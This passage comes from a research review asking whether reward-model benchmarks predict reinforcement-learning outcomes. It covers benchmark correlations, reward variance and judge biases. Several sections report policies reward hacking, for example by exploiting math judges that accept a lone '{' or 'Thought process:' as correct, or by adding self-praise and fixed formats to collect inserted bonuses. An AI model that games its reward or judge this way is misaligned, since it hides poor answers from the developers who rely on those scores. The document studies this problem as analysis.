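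The three reward models built on Llama had the best scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but they worked poorly in training. The one with the highest score, 72.6, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while a matched model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small mismatch may matter. The gap remained when the team repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model.

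In the published scores for the nine good, matched models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.71 with best-of-16 results and −0.26 with PPO results. With only nine models, the 95% intervals are very wide, from 0.09 to 0.93 for best-of-16 and from −0.79 to 0.49 for PPO. Leaving out the lowest-scoring model cuts the best-of-16 correlation to 0.35. The PPO results also cover such a narrow range that their order may be mostly chance. The negative correlation is therefore not evidence that higher benchmark scores make PPO results worse.

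The choice of reward models can even change the sign of the correlation. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is +0.72. Most of that comes from one model, which the team deliberately trained on reversed preferences and which scored 6.1, far below chance. Without it, the correlation is 0.21. A reported correlation with training results is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reward models were obviously bad.

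Other benchmarks did not predict PPO results well either. The team ran the same reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of an older benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. For the nine good, matched models, the correlations between these scores and PPO results range from −0.44 to +0.12.

The PPO figures may also hide some reward hacking. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of the policy across various settings. If a policy improved and then learned to exploit the reward model, the table would show only the improvement.

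*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, similarly found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not reliably lead to a better policy. When trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

### Why accuracy is not enough

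Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, because it picks the answer with the highest reward, whatever the margin. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy tends to produce.

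They measure this with the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean:

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²]

The average is over answers y that the policy samples, and r̄ is their mean reward. Answers that the policy rarely samples therefore have little effect on the average, even if the reward model scores them very differently from the rest.

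As an example, suppose there are four possible answers to a prompt and the policy nearly always gives one of the middle two.

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Reward from judge A | Reward from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Almost none | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Good | 50% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Poor | 50% | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Gibberish | Almost none | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Judge A ranks all six possible pairs correctly, and judge B gets two of them wrong. But judge A's reward variance is 0.0001 and judge B's is 0.25. At the start of training, judge B shifts the policy from poor answers towards good ones 50 times as strongly. Judge A would still be the better choice for best-of-N sampling, for which Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

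They also proved a lower limit on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the limit. It applies to any measure of quality, including the true one.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" measure of quality and trained a small policy with several other reward models. One of these ranked every pair of answers as ArmoRM did, but the team had compressed its scores into a narrower range. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that agreed with ArmoRM on only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers. For the first couple of rounds, training on one of the less accurate reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training on a less accurate model, true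 quality levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one round, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificial one with squeezed scores accounts for much of accuracy's low correlation.

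High variance alone does not guarantee quality either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in the reward it assigned, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match. The best of the four depended on the policy being trained, so no single ranking of reward models could have predicted it for every policy. Reward variance might explain why the Llama reward models improved the Tulu policy so little, but Malik and colleagues did not measure it.

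The theorem concerns training on the raw rewards. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so judge A's difference of 0.02 would count as much as judge B's difference of 1. This removes the slow start but also enlarges errors. If two answers are equally good and the judge gives one of them 0.01 extra for its headings, GRPO treats this as a full-sized difference.

The variance also changes during training, so a measurement on the starting policy goes out of date. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that the policy's answers to a prompt become more alike late in training, and that the reward model then often gives them nearly identical scores.

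### Other attempts to predict training results

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to choose benchmark measures by comparing them with people's judgments of policies. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts: 16,038 human votes between chatbot answers, and a separate set of answers with checkable results.

To find out which measures predicted the results of training, the researchers trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies in blind tests, casting 12,190 votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, but within the margin of error. All nine reward models were popular and did well on the original RewardBench, but their scores on it correlated negatively with how the policies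 did in the blind tests.

The best measures from the new benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the results of training. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted those results better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area, so strength elsewhere does not make up for it.

However, they had tried a dozen measures in a dozen domains. With nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant, and when so many are tested, a few will pass that threshold by chance. They also trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy on a fixed set of better and worse answers. The reward model chose the better answer from 16 samples, much as in best-of-N sampling, and the policy could not adapt its answers to the reward model during training.

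In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict results for answers tailored to one person. Both answers in each pair are of good general quality, but only one covers what a particular user cares about. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 75.9% in any of three subject areas, but close to 98% or more when it could read the user's criteria.

Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve a very small policy, using both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. The next table gives the averages over the three areas. The policy scored 0.136 before training or selection.

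| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personalized preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. With six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, though Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy in both tests.

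The table shows that training is riskier than selection. All six reward models improved the results of best-of-16 sampling, but PPO training with two of them made the policy worse. Ma and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting policy to zero, which may have made such failures more likely.

Two other papers change how verdicts are scored. *R-Align* (2026) compares generative judges by the policies trained on them. On one dataset, the share of correct verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the policies' results, while a stricter score that also checks the judge's rationale correlated at 0.95. Every judge was right on 73% to 76% of the pairs, so the share of correct verdicts barely distinguished them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights wrong rankings by how much they would harm training, since some do no harm and a few help. This weighting usually improved the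 correlation with training results, but the correlation could still be weak.

### How training makes a rare flaw common

Benchmarks can also fail because training changes the answers that the judge sees. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that the judge rewards. In a test on 350 of the policy's answers, the flaw would not appear at all about 70% of the time. Among 1,000 answers, the chance that it appears at least once is

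1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

and a training run samples many thousands.

With best-of-16 sampling, at most 1.6% of the chosen answers can have the flaw, even if the judge always scores flawed answers highest. This is because only 1.6% of the sets of 16 samples contain a flawed answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update makes the flaw more likely in the next round of samples.

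The penalty in the PPO formula determines how far this can go. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose β is 0.05 and all answers get the same reward except flawed ones, which get 0.5 points more. This multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises the share of flawed answers from 0.1% to 96%. If the flaw adds only 0.1 points, the share rises to 0.7%. In either case, the flaw could lower a judge's measured accuracy before training by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

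Real training runs stop well before this optimum, so results also depend on when training stops. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters improved slowly under the gold-standard judge for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster afterwards, so a short trial run would have missed most of the improvement.

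One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers and then continue training the policy. Wolf and colleagues did this four times with a small policy, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Keeping the preference data from all the rounds worked best. Exploitation decreased from round to round, but every variant they tried still had a small amount after the fourth.

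### Flaws measured before training and exploited afterwards

The most direct way to test a bias probe is to measure a judge's flaws, train a policy on that judge, and see which flaws the policy exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did this with seven judges that check answers to math problems against a reference answer. Their known flaws included accepting a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

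For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the judge accepted it and how often the starting policy produced it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure. Suppose the policy writes pattern A in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while pattern B appears in 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts it 95% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the judge rewards A about 3.1 times and B about 1.2 times. The policy should therefore exploit A first, even though a bias probe would rank B as the worse flaw.

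A pattern took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure, as predicted. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in only 6 of those 12. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct every time.

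On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often. That judge had been fine-tuned from the other and had an accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

To get exploitation within 300 steps, the researchers first had to teach the policy to produce the patterns, because only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy matched any of them. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. A flaw in 0.1% of answers that the judge always accepts has an exposure of 0.26. The patterns that took over had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. At an exposure of 0.26, collecting that many would take roughly 900 to 3,100 steps if the flaw did not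 spread in the meantime. A rare flaw that does no harm in a short run may therefore still take over in a longer one.

Exposure also predicts only the first flaw. In several runs, the pattern that took over first later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often. Fixing the flaw with the highest exposure doesn't end the problem either. When the researchers blocked one pattern by rule in four runs, another took over, and they had correctly predicted which one in three of the four.

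Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, inserted biases into a judge instead of measuring existing ones. Their judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 points if an answer had a feature such as certain words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

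Policies exploited the bias in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. The bonus was the same size each time, so testing only the judge would have made all eight look equally serious. But on instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for favoured words, step 301 for format and step 478 for self-praise, and the policy never exploited blessings.

The policy exploited the feature sooner when it was already more common in good answers early in training. In those cases, the policy learned the feature along with the skills that actually improved its answers. This pattern is tentative because there were only six exploited cases, but it is worrying for length and formatting, which often accompany good answers.

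Only some tests showed the harm. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the policy rewarded for self-praise fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the one trained without the bonus scored 47.4. After training on instruction-following tasks, the policy rewarded for self-praise lost a quarter of its starting score on a test of that skill. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers, the same policy scored slightly higher than it had before training.

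The two studies show that exploitation depends on the policy as well as the judge. Neither started from an ordinary judge's measured preference for length or headings, so there is still little direct evidence on how well probes for those biases predict what a policy will do.

### From reward models to prompted judges

RewardBench 2, Preference Proxy Evaluations and the experiments on reward variance all used trained reward models, so they offer only indirect evidence about what happens when a developer revises a prompted judge's rubric and trains a policy on its scores. Their results plausibly carry over, since a policy responds to rewards whatever their source. But a prompted judge typically gives whole-number scores on a short scale, with many ties, and a new rubric can change both the judge's biases and how often ties occur. Apart from the policies that Ding and colleagues trained on labels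 from altered rubrics, there is little direct evidence about the effects of such revisions.

The nearest comparison is in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, where Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy separately with each of five prompted judges, using the same rubrics and prompt. On HealthBench, the resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores was about half the gain from training with the best judge.

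The policies also learned to write longer answers. Before training, 4% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the share ranged from 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 97% with gpt-oss-120b. Without a length-bias score for each judge from before training, it is unclear whether a probe would have predicted this ranking of the judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share from 43% to 0.2%, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers, so the evaluation would probably have missed any fault that GPT-4o-mini missed in training.

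Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tested a bias fix by measuring its effect on the trained policy, which few others have done. A policy trained on the average of two judges' ratings scored 0.307, between the scores of the policies trained with each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the most disagreement between the judges raised the score to 0.347. A version that also gave more weight to the more confident judge scored 0.364, though it used a different pair of judges.
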